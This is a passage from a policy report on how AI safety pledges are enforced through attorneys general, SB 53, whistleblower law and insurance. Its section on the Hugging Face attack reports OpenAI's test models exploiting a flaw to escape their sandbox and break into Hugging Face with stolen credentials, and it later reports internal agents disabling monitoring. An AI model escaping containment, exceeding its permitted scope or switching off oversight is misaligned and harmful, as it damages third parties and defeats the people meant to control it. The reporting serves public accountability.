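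Public nuisance law covers conduct, such as blocking a road or polluting the air, that interferes with rights shared by a whole community. It suits AI risks unusually well because a court can order a company to remove a danger before it causes a disaster. Courts disagree about how far to extend it. Paint companies paid $305 million in 2019 to settle a California nuisance case over lead paint, but in 2021 Oklahoma's supreme court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, partly because it did not want nuisance law to cover the sale of lawful products.

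### Charity law and OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and attorneys general supervise how charities use their assets. California Attorney General Rob Bonta therefore had a say in the company's plan to restructure. His office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) describes a year-and-a-half investigation. In return for not opposing the plan, Bonta obtained commitments that charitable assets would serve their intended purpose, that safety would take priority and that OpenAI would stay in California.

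The agreement is binding and requires an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model, according to a Politico report summarised in Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware, whose attorney general negotiated similar terms and announced that the committee could stop a model's release.

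So OpenAI has made safety promises to named officials who can enforce them, whereas no summit pledge has such an enforcer. It made them because it wanted those officials' approval for something valuable. Attorneys general have no comparable leverage over Google or Meta, because neither was ever a charity.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The biggest test of these powers so far began with an OpenAI experiment in July 2026. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks. OpenAI kept the models in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only outside connection was an internal service that fetched software from public libraries.

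The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and used it to move from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. Hugging Face looked like it might store the answers to the test, so the models broke into its systems, partly with stolen passwords or other credentials. According to KQED, OpenAI had told the models to hack, but not to leave the test environment.

About 700 agents took part in the attack over roughly two and a half days, according to the state's account in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face stopped the attack itself and disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI publicly accepted responsibility on 21 July. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets. OpenAI said the incident had not affected customer data, which is consistent with that finding only if OpenAI meant its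 own customers.

Attorneys general from both parties reacted. On 3 August, the Iowa Attorney General's Office announced that Brenna Bird, a Republican, was leading 15 states in demanding transparency from OpenAI (*Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). In a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, they said the company might have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws (City & State Pennsylvania, 2026). Bonta, a Democrat, had opened a formal investigation by early September. He served a subpoena on 30 September (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026).

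### Why SB 53 did not require a report

California had a law on dangerous AI incidents, but state officials concluded that this one did not meet the reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. SB 53 requires developers to report four kinds of critical safety incident:

- theft of, tampering with or other unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or injury;
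- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

Nobody died or was hurt in the attack on Hugging Face, and no one has suggested that the damage came near $1 billion. The remaining possibility is deception, but the law exempts deception during an evaluation designed to provoke it, and KQED concluded that OpenAI's experiment fell within that exemption. The wording leaves some room for argument, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, not deception. Even if the exemption didn't apply, the state would have had to show that the models deceived OpenAI, and most of what they did was exploit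 flaws in software.

A later disclosure may come closer to meeting the definition. In October OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had suppressed monitoring alerts and disabled monitoring. If those agents were doing ordinary work, the exemption for evaluations would not apply, but the state would still have to prove a greater risk of catastrophe.

The gap was partly deliberate. According to the legislature's analysis, amendments narrowed some categories of incident to those that cause harm. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, told KQED in July that the law was still strong. By September he was saying that the governor should have signed his earlier bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to report some dangerous autonomous behaviour even if it had hurt nobody.

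A state that wants to prevent a catastrophe most needs to hear about near misses, because a report made after a model has killed someone may come too late. New York and Illinois copied California's definition, so their shorter deadlines would not have applied to the Hugging Face attack either.

### California's lawsuit

Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November under California's general laws. According to *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026), he accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by building and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards.

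The deception claim is that OpenAI falsely assured people that it ran dangerous experiments under strict control and constant oversight. In the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had escaped and were misusing other people's systems, and that it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it. He also accuses the company of failing to follow its own internal policies, which is close to accusing it of breaking a pledge.

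The public nuisance claim covers more than one attack. California says that similar incidents affected software databases, public information sites and a foreign government's health records, and that OpenAI's experiments endanger any computer connected to the internet. The state needs this broader argument because an attack on a single company may not count as an injury to the public.

The investigation has already produced information that the public did not have, which shows that an attorney general can partly overcome a lack of information by demanding it. OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. By the state's count, the company had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents. The two totals may use different definitions, but journalists and campaigners could not ask about the larger one because they did not have it.

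Subpoena power has limits too. Bonta complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas mostly with blog posts, other public material and a few dozen redacted messages, and that it refused to give details of every incident.

OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to address the problem and had worked constructively with the attorney general. He also complained that the suit singles out OpenAI for a difficulty every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Other labs' failures would not excuse OpenAI if it misled people about its own precautions. But the suit risks punishing openness. KQED noted in July that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed containment failures. Developers that had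 said nothing might conclude that silence was safer.

California is asking the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the danger. It also seeks civil penalties, the return of money or property the company obtained improperly, and any profits from the violations. An order could do more for safety than the money because it could specify what monitoring OpenAI must have. That would leave the company less room to dispute its obligations than the Seoul text or its own framework does.

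### What the penalties could add up to

The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls, OpenAI Group. Each violation could therefore cost them a combined $5,000. The total depends mainly on what the court counts as a violation.

The table assumes that the maximum penalty applies and that both defendants are responsible every time. It compares the results with annual revenue of $20 billion, roughly the annualised figure that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, gave for 2025. OpenAI's current revenue is probably higher, which would make every penalty smaller by comparison. The figure of one million readers is an assumption, and the 17,000 actions come from Hugging Face's own count.

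| What counts as one violation | Number | Total penalty | Time OpenAI needs to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each loss of control OpenAI admitted to the state | 80 | $400,000 | 11 minutes |
| Each agent in the attack | 700 | $3.5 million | 1.5 hours |
| Each automated action in the attack | 17,000 | $85 million | 1.5 days |
| Each Californian who read a misleading statement | 1 million | $5 billion | 3 months |

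A state could most plausibly reach a large total penalty by counting each misleading statement as a violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh implants, based on roughly 240,000 violations at $1,250 each. The same count and rate would cost a single OpenAI defendant about five and a half days' revenue. The Johnson & Johnson case took almost six years from the state's complaint to the appeal ruling, long enough for a developer to release many generations of models.

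SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is about 26 minutes of revenue. In the earlier invented example, keeping a safety pledge cost each developer $200 million a year. Penalties would match that only if the state proved 200 violations of SB 53 every year, or 40,000 violations by both defendants under the Unfair Competition Law. A company that cared only about money would also discount these sums by its chance of never being caught.

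### Which cases attorneys general choose

Attorneys general do not depend on developers for access to models, and most are elected, so they are more independent of the industry than the safety institutes are. But elections give them a reason to choose cases that voters understand. In June 2026 Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, over harm to ChatGPT users (SiliconANGLE, *Florida AG sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). By November at least eight states had sued OpenAI over chatbots that they say hurt children or encouraged suicide and violence, according to Boone.

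The Hugging Face case shows that attorneys general will also take on a technical safety failure, at least when there is an obvious victim and the company has admitted its role. A skipped test for biological weapons would involve no obvious victim and no admission. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, where nobody had been hurt, Bonta's office would not say whether it was investigating. This proves little, since many prosecutors decline to comment on investigations. But the attorney general's discretion matters a great deal under the frontier statutes, because nobody else can sue for their penalties.

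Attorneys general also have few staff. The complaint against OpenAI lists eight lawyers besides Bonta. More people may be working on the case, but the state has other cases to pursue, and OpenAI can hire as many law firms as it can afford. States can share the work through coalitions like Iowa's. New York and Illinois will also charge large developers for the cost of administering their laws, but the money goes to the agencies that receive the reports, so it may not help the lawyers who bring lawsuits.

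### Federal attempts to override state laws

Congress could end much of this enforcement by passing a law that overrides state AI laws. SB 53, by its own terms, does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. After the attempts in Congress described earlier stalled, Donald Trump issued an executive order in December 2025 directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. He also used the order to threaten some states with the loss of federal broadband money. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration still needs a court ruling or an act of Congress.

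That effort continues in December 2026 but has not settled the matter. In July, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine called the three statutes a de facto national standard because developers will operate in all three states. In November, Singer and colleagues still described federal policy on frontier AI as undecided and suggested that the federal government could learn from California's experience.

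A federal law aimed at state AI statutes would remove the duty to follow a safety framework, but it would not necessarily stop California's case against OpenAI, because laws against deception and nuisance apply to every business. Whether those laws survived would depend on how broadly Congress wrote the override.

The nearest federal counterpart to a state attorney general is the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces a national ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. It can demand information from a company before deciding whether to sue. It has sent Anthropic such a demand, though a demand does not mean the commission has found wrongdoing. The president appoints the commissioners, so they are more likely than elected state officials to share the White House's priorities. If Congress overrode the states completely, the commission would be the main public body left that could treat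 a broken safety promise as deception.

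## Employees and whistleblowers

California's attorney general learned only through an investigation that OpenAI had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Some of OpenAI's employees must have known already. Employees run the safety tests, write up the results and attend the meetings where managers decide whether to release a model. They can therefore check whether a company is keeping Seoul promises that outsiders cannot verify, for example by seeing whether a model has crossed a danger threshold and whether the company held it back. But few of them see everything. A tester may know that a model failed without knowing why the company's leaders accepted the risk.

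### What employees can do with what they know

Objecting internally is usually the easiest option. Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher at OpenAI, says he worked with its executives and board to broker a commitment between companies to keep AI reasoning understandable. If so, an employee helped create a new pledge without a leak or a lawsuit. But the managers who receive an objection may have broken the promise themselves, and they control the objector's job. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said the firing was unrelated to her objection and accused her of discriminating against a male colleague, which she denies.

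An employee who resigns gains credibility by giving up pay, but loses access to new information. William Saunders left OpenAI in February 2024, worried about its pursuit of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. That September he told a US Senate committee how companies silence people who leave, according to the San Francisco Public Press.

Reports to a regulator are harder to assess because they are usually confidential. SB 53 exempts them from public records requests. From January 2027, the attorney general must publish an anonymised annual summary of reports from the employees the law covers. These summaries will provide the first official evidence of whether anyone uses the system.

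Telling a journalist can work much faster, but it offers the least legal protection.

Employees can also refuse work as a group, which is most effective when the company cannot easily replace them. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract expire and promised not to build AI for weapons. It dropped that promise in February 2025.

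### The non-disparagement dispute and the "right to warn"

Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise never to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Saunders told the Senate committee that the agreement also barred employees from revealing that they had signed it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign, putting nearly $2 million at risk.

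The news site Vox exposed the practice in May 2024. Within days OpenAI said it would not cancel anyone's vested shares, and it released most former employees from the agreements. Altman said the company had already begun to revise its exit paperwork, but the releases followed the press coverage. This is one of the clearest cases of employees changing a developer's conduct, although they changed a contract rather than a safety practice.

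In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help, because the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked companies to end non-disparagement agreements, set up an anonymous way to raise concerns, and not retaliate against people who went public after other channels failed.

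SB 53 now requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The company must send monthly updates to the person who made a report and share reports with its directors every quarter. The letter may have contributed to these requirements, but an expert panel appointed by California's governor had also recommended whistleblower protection. SB 53 does not expressly protect employees who go public.

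### The revolt that restored Sam Altman

The most successful staff revolt at a frontier developer aimed to reinstate a chief executive rather than enforce a safety commitment. On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

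The employees were not trying to enforce a safety pledge. Many were loyal to Altman, and the board had explained its decision poorly. They also had a financial motive, because his removal threatened a planned sale of employee shares that valued the company at about $86 billion.

The November 2023 revolt at OpenAI showed that employees acting together can overrule a developer's board. But that board was supposed to put OpenAI's mission ahead of profit, so employees can also use this power to weaken a body meant to restrain the company. Only 13 people signed the right-to-warn letter seven months later. Employees could probably force a developer to keep almost any pledge if most of them threatened to leave, but no safety issue has yet united that many of them.

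### Fears about unreleased models in November 2026

On 24 November 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. Its sources, more than two dozen people familiar with the debates, said the models were difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be solved, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees said executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were.

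Outsiders need this kind of information to judge whether a company is keeping its Seoul promise to hold back dangerous models. Keeping a model for internal use might not satisfy the promise, which covers development as well as deployment. But the sources were anonymous, and the report did not identify a threshold that a particular model had crossed. It is also unclear what share of the two companies' staff agree with the sources.

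OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security. Both companies described steps they had already taken, so their responses don't show that the leaks changed anything.

### Who the law protects

A worker thinking of reporting a danger needs to know whether the law covers them, what they can report, whom they can tell and what happens if the company retaliates. The table compares SB 53, the EU's rules and the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in the US Senate in May 2025.

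| | California's SB 53 | EU law | Federal bill (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered? | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees, contractors, shareholders and board members | Current and former employees and independent contractors |
| What can they report? | A danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 | A breach of the AI Act | A violation of federal law, a security lapse that could let someone steal an advanced AI system, or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" |
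| Whom can they tell? | The attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a covered colleague with power to investigate | The employer or a public authority, and the public in limited circumstances | A regulator, law enforcement, a member of Congress, a manager or a colleague with power to act |
| What is the remedy? | A court order against retaliation, and legal fees | Interim relief and compensation through national courts | Reinstatement, double back pay and compensation |

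An employee who sues under California's SB 53 must show that their whistleblowing probably contributed to the company's decision to punish them. The company must then prove, to a higher standard, that it would have done the same anyway. A judge can block the retaliation while the case continues, and the order stays in force during an appeal.

The financial remedies are less clear. Luskin (2025) notes in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* that the law does not spell out back pay or damages. In *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, LawAI expects damages to be available through a retaliation suit, but notes that the state can fine a company only $10,000 for each act of retaliation.

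California's general whistleblower law covers a much larger group because it protects any employee who has reasonable cause to report a violation of the law to the government. An engineer outside the safety team can therefore report a large developer for breaking its own safety framework. But an employee may not know whether SB 53 applies to their employer. In January 2026, LawAI could identify only OpenAI and xAI as frontier developers from public information, and only OpenAI as a large frontier developer.

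**The EU.** In November 2025, the European AI Office opened a confidential reporting channel that also accepts anonymous reports (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). The Office promises to confirm receipt within seven working days and normally to report what it has done within three months. According to eucrim, legal protection against retaliation has applied automatically to reports about the AI Act only since 2 August 2026. An engineer in San Francisco can use the channel if they work for a company the AI Office supervises, but would probably struggle to use European law to challenge a dismissal in California.

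The federal bill has supporters in both parties but had not left committee by June 2026, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. That month Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues were still urging Congress to improve and pass the protections in late August.

### The late amendments to SB 53

Early drafts of SB 53 protected contractors, board members and every employee. In early September 2025, shortly before the final votes, amendments limited the new protection to employees in safety roles. This left out contractors, who often outnumber employees at AI companies and some of whom carry out safety tests. The San Francisco Public Press reported that the bill's author, Scott Wiener, had made or agreed to the changes while negotiating with industry. Wiener later said he could not recall the details.

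Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the compromise. He said that protecting too many people would make it more likely that some would use the law unfairly, and that legislators also had to consider companies' trade secrets. LawAI sees some merit in the narrower definition, since safety staff are best placed to judge a catastrophic risk.

Other critics thought even the narrower version went too far. *More on SB 53*, an article published in the newsletter Out of Control before the law passed, called the protections a "layoff shield" because an employee facing dismissal could file a weak complaint and persuade a judge to pause the dismissal for months. The final law allows companies to discipline a whistleblower for unrelated conduct, but they may still have to argue in court that the conduct was unrelated.

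The complaint about contractors is justified, because they know a great deal about how companies test their models, and the law could have protected trade secrets by limiting whom contractors may tell. But the San Francisco Public Press overstated the law's limits when it said that warnings made before harm occurs are not protected. According to AGORA's copy of the law, a covered employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that a catastrophic risk exists. The real obstacle is the law's threshold for a catastrophic risk, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. New York's general whistleblower law can protect someone who reports a serious danger even if it threatens only one person.

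### When a broken pledge is not a broken law

Suppose an engineer in California discovers that her company has decided not to let the UK's AI Security Institute test a new model. She believes this breaks the agreement developers made at Bletchley, so she tells the institute.

SB 53 would probably not protect her. No law requires the company to give the British institute access, and a skipped test does not by itself show that more than 50 people are in danger. The institute is also not a federal authority or the state attorney general. The company could dismiss her for breaching confidentiality. Luskin points out that California also lets employees sue over dismissals that violate public policy, but the courts expect that policy to come from a constitution, statute or regulation, and a summit pledge is none of these.

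She would have a better case if the company had promised British testing in its published framework, or had falsely claimed to be keeping its promise, because breaking the framework or making such a false claim could violate SB 53. She would need to report it to an American authority instead of the institute. Employees of listed companies, which now include Anthropic, may have another route. Federal law protects them if they report fraud against shareholders, which might include a safety claim that misled investors.

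The proposed federal law would not fully close the gap. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) warn in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that the bill covers violations of federal law but not of state laws such as SB 53. They also object to the requirement that the company must have failed to "appropriately respond" to a danger, because an employer could cite almost any response as a defence.

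Outside evaluators are another weak point. On 1 October 2026, OpenAI fired Balesni and two other safety researchers, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, two days after it signed the White House accord, in which it promised to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. The researchers said OpenAI had punished them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information.

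Korbak had been a contact for one of the evaluators investigating the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni said he was told he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations (Koch, 2026, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*). Wang said she had accidentally opened an executive's email and reported it within minutes. The public evidence does not show who is right. Even if the researchers are right, SB 53 does not list outside evaluators among the people an employee may tell, nor does it protect the evaluators.

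### Money, visas and mission

Employees have more reason than most people to care whether a developer keeps its safety pledges, since many joined because they thought AI could be dangerous and wanted to make it safer. But the same belief can keep them quiet if they think their employer is more careful than its rivals, because they may worry that a scandal would help a more reckless company take the lead. Both sides in the Altman dispute appealed to OpenAI's mission.

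Employees' pay gives them a stake in the company's success. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported median pay of about $557,000 a year for Anthropic engineers, with 44% to 57% of it, or roughly $245,000 to $317,000, in equity. Those shares could lose value if an engineer exposed a broken pledge. The engineer could also lose any unvested shares, and courts have not settled whether a whistleblower can recover them.

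In the earlier invented example, someone who cared about each stranger's losses a thousandth as much as their own valued a year of compliance at about $10 million. For that person, risking $2 million, as Kokotajlo did, would be worthwhile if speaking out had at least a one-in-five chance of securing a year's compliance. If it secured ten years, a one-in-fifty chance would be enough, but few employees could be confident of even that.

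Many foreign employees work on visas that depend on their employer, so dismissal could force them and their families to leave the country. The federal bill does not mention immigration status. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to let whistleblowers stay and work while their complaints are pending.

Confidentiality agreements can deter employees from speaking out even when a court would not enforce them, because employees may not know that or may be unable to afford the lawsuit. SB 53 bars companies from using contracts to block the reports it protects, and the federal bill would prevent workers from signing away their rights. Neither would free an employee to give a journalist confidential test results.

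## Insurers and shareholders

Unlike employees, who may lose money by exposing a broken safety promise, an insurer can profit from preventing one, because it pays out less when its customers are careful. If a developer buys liability cover, which compensates people it harms, the insurer has a financial reason to check whether the developer runs the tests it promised in Seoul.

### How an insurer acts as a regulator

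An insurer can inspect a business before covering it, require certain precautions, charge less to customers who take them, and refuse to renew policies for those who don't. For example, it might ask a developer to let outside engineers watch its tests for dangerous capabilities, and charge a higher premium until the developer fixed the problems they found.

LawAI explains that insurers have a financial incentive to reduce their customers' risks. Safer customers are cheaper to cover, so an insurer that makes its customers safer can offer lower premiums and win business from its rivals. It also keeps whatever it saves on claims under policies it has already sold. Car insurers, for instance, offer safety training and fit devices that record how people drive.

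The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012) that insurers can sometimes control risky behaviour better than the state can. Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz countered in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) that insurers often do little to reduce risk. An insurer can profit by predicting losses and charging for them, and if it pays for research into preventing them, its competitors can copy the results.

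Steam boilers are the classic example of insurers improving safety. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company opened in Connecticut in 1866, when boilers often exploded. Its engineers inspected the boilers it covered, and the company drew up standards for building them. Explosions became much rarer, though partly because states later made boiler codes compulsory. The insurer had many past explosions to learn from, and each one damaged only the surrounding area.

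Cyber insurance is a closer parallel to AI, and its record is worse. FDD, a Washington think tank, complained in its *2026 TRIP Effectiveness Report* (2026), a submission to the US Treasury, that insurers rely on customers' own descriptions of their security and have not enforced the precautions customers promise. The market collects more than $14 billion a year in premiums, so small size is no longer much of an excuse. Schwarcz and another scholar, Josephine Wolff, whom LawAI quotes, are sceptical that insurers will do better with AI.

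### When a discount would pay for a pledge

Suppose a developer buys $1 billion of cover against claims for cyberattacks by its models. The insurer thinks there is a 10% chance each year of a claim for the full amount, or a 4% chance if the developer monitors its models as it has pledged to. To cover its own costs and profit, the insurer adds 25% to the expected claims.

The premium is $125 million without monitoring (10% of $1 billion, plus a quarter of that amount) and $50 million with it, so keeping the pledge earns a discount of $75 million a year. The developer comes out $25 million ahead if monitoring costs $50 million, but if it costs $100 million, the discount is too small to persuade a company that cares only about money.

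The insurer also has to check that a developer monitors its models, because one that falsely claimed to do so would pay $50 million for cover that costs the insurer an average of $100 million in claims.

The next table applies the same method to the $10 trillion catastrophe invented earlier, with its 0.1% annual chance divided equally among five developers.

| | Cyberattack | Catastrophe, with $1 billion of cover | Catastrophe, with full cover |
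|---|---|---|---|
| Annual chance of a claim if the developer breaks the pledge | 10% | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| Annual chance if it keeps the pledge | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Most the insurer would pay | $1 billion | $1 billion | $10 trillion |
| Discount for keeping the pledge | $75 million | $250,000 | $2.5 billion |
| Cost of keeping the pledge | $50 million | $200 million | $200 million |

No insurer could pay for the whole disaster. All the property and casualty insurers in the United States together have somewhat more than $1 trillion in capital, and that has to support every policy they sell. An insurer that could pay for the whole disaster would be a strong enforcer, because its discount for compliance would be more than 12 times the cost of complying. With a realistic limit on the payout, the discount shrinks to almost nothing, since the insurer has no reason to charge for losses it will never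 pay.

Rare losses are also hard to price. A developer with a 0.02% annual risk of catastrophe has a 99.8% chance of getting through ten years without one. If the risk were ten times higher, the chance would still be 98%. An insurer can therefore learn very little from a clean record about whether a developer's risk is the lower or the higher one.

Correlated losses are hard to insure even when each one is small. An insurer might cover 100 hospitals, each with a 1% annual chance of losing $10 million. If the losses are independent, $50 million is enough to pay the claims in all but about one year in 2,000. If every hospital uses the same AI model and a single flaw would disable them all, the average loss is unchanged, but the insurer needs $1 billion. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re has warned that flaws in widely used models could cause simultaneous losses across industries and countries,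 according to Bolivar's *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*. Kevin Kalinich of Aon, another broker, told Reinsurance News that traditional insurance depends on uncorrelated risks.

### The insurance market in 2026

Most businesses carry general liability insurance, which pays when they injure someone or damage property. Verisk, whose ISO unit writes standard wording for American insurers, now offers three optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation. The second removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, and the third only for injuries and damage from a company's products or finished work. In August, *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) cited Alana McMullin, a lawyer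 who works on insurance disputes, as saying that insurers were increasingly asking state regulators for permission to use these exclusions. By November, exclusions were also spreading through professional liability policies, according to *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026).

*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) explains that insurers are retreating from covering AI partly because they cannot see or verify which AI systems their customers run. But the retreat is uneven. In June, Insurance Insider's *Is the market headed towards a second silent cyber problem with AI?* pointed out that AI is hard to separate from the rest of a company's activities and that falling prices made insurers reluctant to exclude it from coverage.

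Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 55 types of AI threat with 26 insurance products, add-ons and exclusions. They found that insurers explicitly cover some threats and exclude others, and that a further set falls outside conventional private insurance. Cover can also be "silent", meaning that an insurer may have to pay for an AI loss that nobody had in mind when writing an older policy. Silent cover does not help enforcement, because an insurer that has not noticed a risk will neither charge for it nor inspect it.

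Specialist insurers now offer some of the missing cover. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company has its own standard for AI agents, AIUC-1, which customers can meet through audits and tests. Other specialists evaluate a model before covering it, according to Armilla's *The Next Guardrail for AI Is the Insurance Market*, which is partly promotional because Armilla sells this kind of cover. AI Central's *The coverage gap* describes the new policies as narrow, with conditions on how the customer governs its AI.

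This is close to what Hartford's engineers did for boilers, but most of the customers are businesses that use AI. Armilla acknowledges that frontier developers may be able to cover claims with their own money. The specialists' inspections may therefore miss the companies that signed in Seoul, unless business customers start demanding safety evidence from their AI suppliers. That could happen, because early court rulings have tended to hold the business using the AI liable, according to Insurance Insider.

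#### Anthropic's filing

Anthropic filed for a public share sale on 26 October 2026 and had to disclose its risks to investors. It warned that any single insurer, and perhaps even the whole industry, might lack "sufficient capacity" to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It also said that its current insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Too big to be insured?*).

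Companies have a legal incentive to list every danger they can think of in such a document, so the warning is not a forecast. But insurance already falls short for more ordinary losses. According to the filing, it did not fully pay for a $1.5 billion copyright settlement (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). Anthropic had also given some indemnities (promises to cover another party's losses) without an upper limit, and the cost of insuring its directors was rising.

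### Why exclusion removes the insurer as an enforcer

An insurer that excludes AI losses pays nothing if a developer skips a test and harm follows, so it has no reason to send an inspector. It also can't influence the developer by offering a discount for keeping a pledge or threatening to withdraw cover.

AI Central, by contrast, calls exclusions "a form of regulation". They take effect when a policy is renewed, without a legislature or a court. A business that has to pay for its own AI mistakes may well use AI more carefully. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* likewise expects companies without cover to face direct liability for their systems' false claims. It suggests stronger safety standards to make insurers willing to return.

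Bearing its own losses should make a developer more careful about accidents it can afford, but it does little to prevent a disaster that would bankrupt the company. An insurance exclusion also doesn't show whether a developer has broken a pledge, because cautious and reckless developers lose the same cover.

### Proposals to bring insurers back

A legislature could make liability insurance compulsory for frontier developers, as most American states do for drivers. This would give insurers strong influence, because a developer that none of them would cover could not legally operate. But the law would have to set a minimum amount of cover. If the minimum were $1 billion, the discount for preventing the hypothetical catastrophe would still be only $250,000. If it were $10 trillion, no insurer could sell the policy, and the requirement would effectively ban frontier developers from operating.

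Compulsory cover could also make developers less careful, because their insurers would pay for harm the developers cause. *Negative Effects from Mandatory AI Liability Insurance* argues that insurers can limit this effect by making customers share the cost, basing premiums on risk and supervising customers directly. According to the memo, insurers would still struggle with correlated losses and with harm too large for a company to pay for, but cover should improve incentives at developers with little capital. Limiting carelessness this way depends on insurers supervising their customers, which cyber insurers have mostly failed to do.

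A public backstop would deal with the limit on insurers' capital. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the operator of a large American nuclear plant must carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every reactor operator contributes, up to a total of about $16 billion. The law caps the industry's liability there and leaves Congress to decide what to do about any costs above that. Since each operator may have to pay for another's accident, they all have a reason to watch each other, and they run an inspection body to do this.

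Five AI developers could match the nuclear pool by promising $3.2 billion each. That would give each of them a serious stake in its rivals' safety, but the pool would cover only 0.16% of the $10 trillion disaster. A cap on liability would also remove whatever incentive developers have to prevent losses above the cap. A federal regulator licenses and inspects nuclear plants, so the government does not have to rely on insurers to keep reactors safe. The United States has no equivalent regulator for frontier AI.

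Terrorism insurance is the other common model. The September 11 attacks cost insurers more than $30 billion, and many then refused to cover terrorism. In 2002 Congress created a programme to share future losses with them. It expires in 2027, and FDD (2025) recommends that Congress use the renewal to create a similar one for cyberattacks. FDD (2026) proposed a version to the Treasury in which insurers would bear a defined share of losses and taxpayers would recover their money afterwards. Bearing part of the loss would preserve some of insurers' motive to inspect, but FDD's account of the cyber market suggests that more capital alone would not make them inspect.

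Under the terrorism programme, the government also requires insurers to estimate what hypothetical attacks would cost them, and this feature would be easier to copy. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) proposes the same exercise for severe AI risks. Insurers would have to consider losses for which they have no past data, and regulators could see how many companies depend on the same model. The exercise would not require anyone to sell a policy or inspect a developer.

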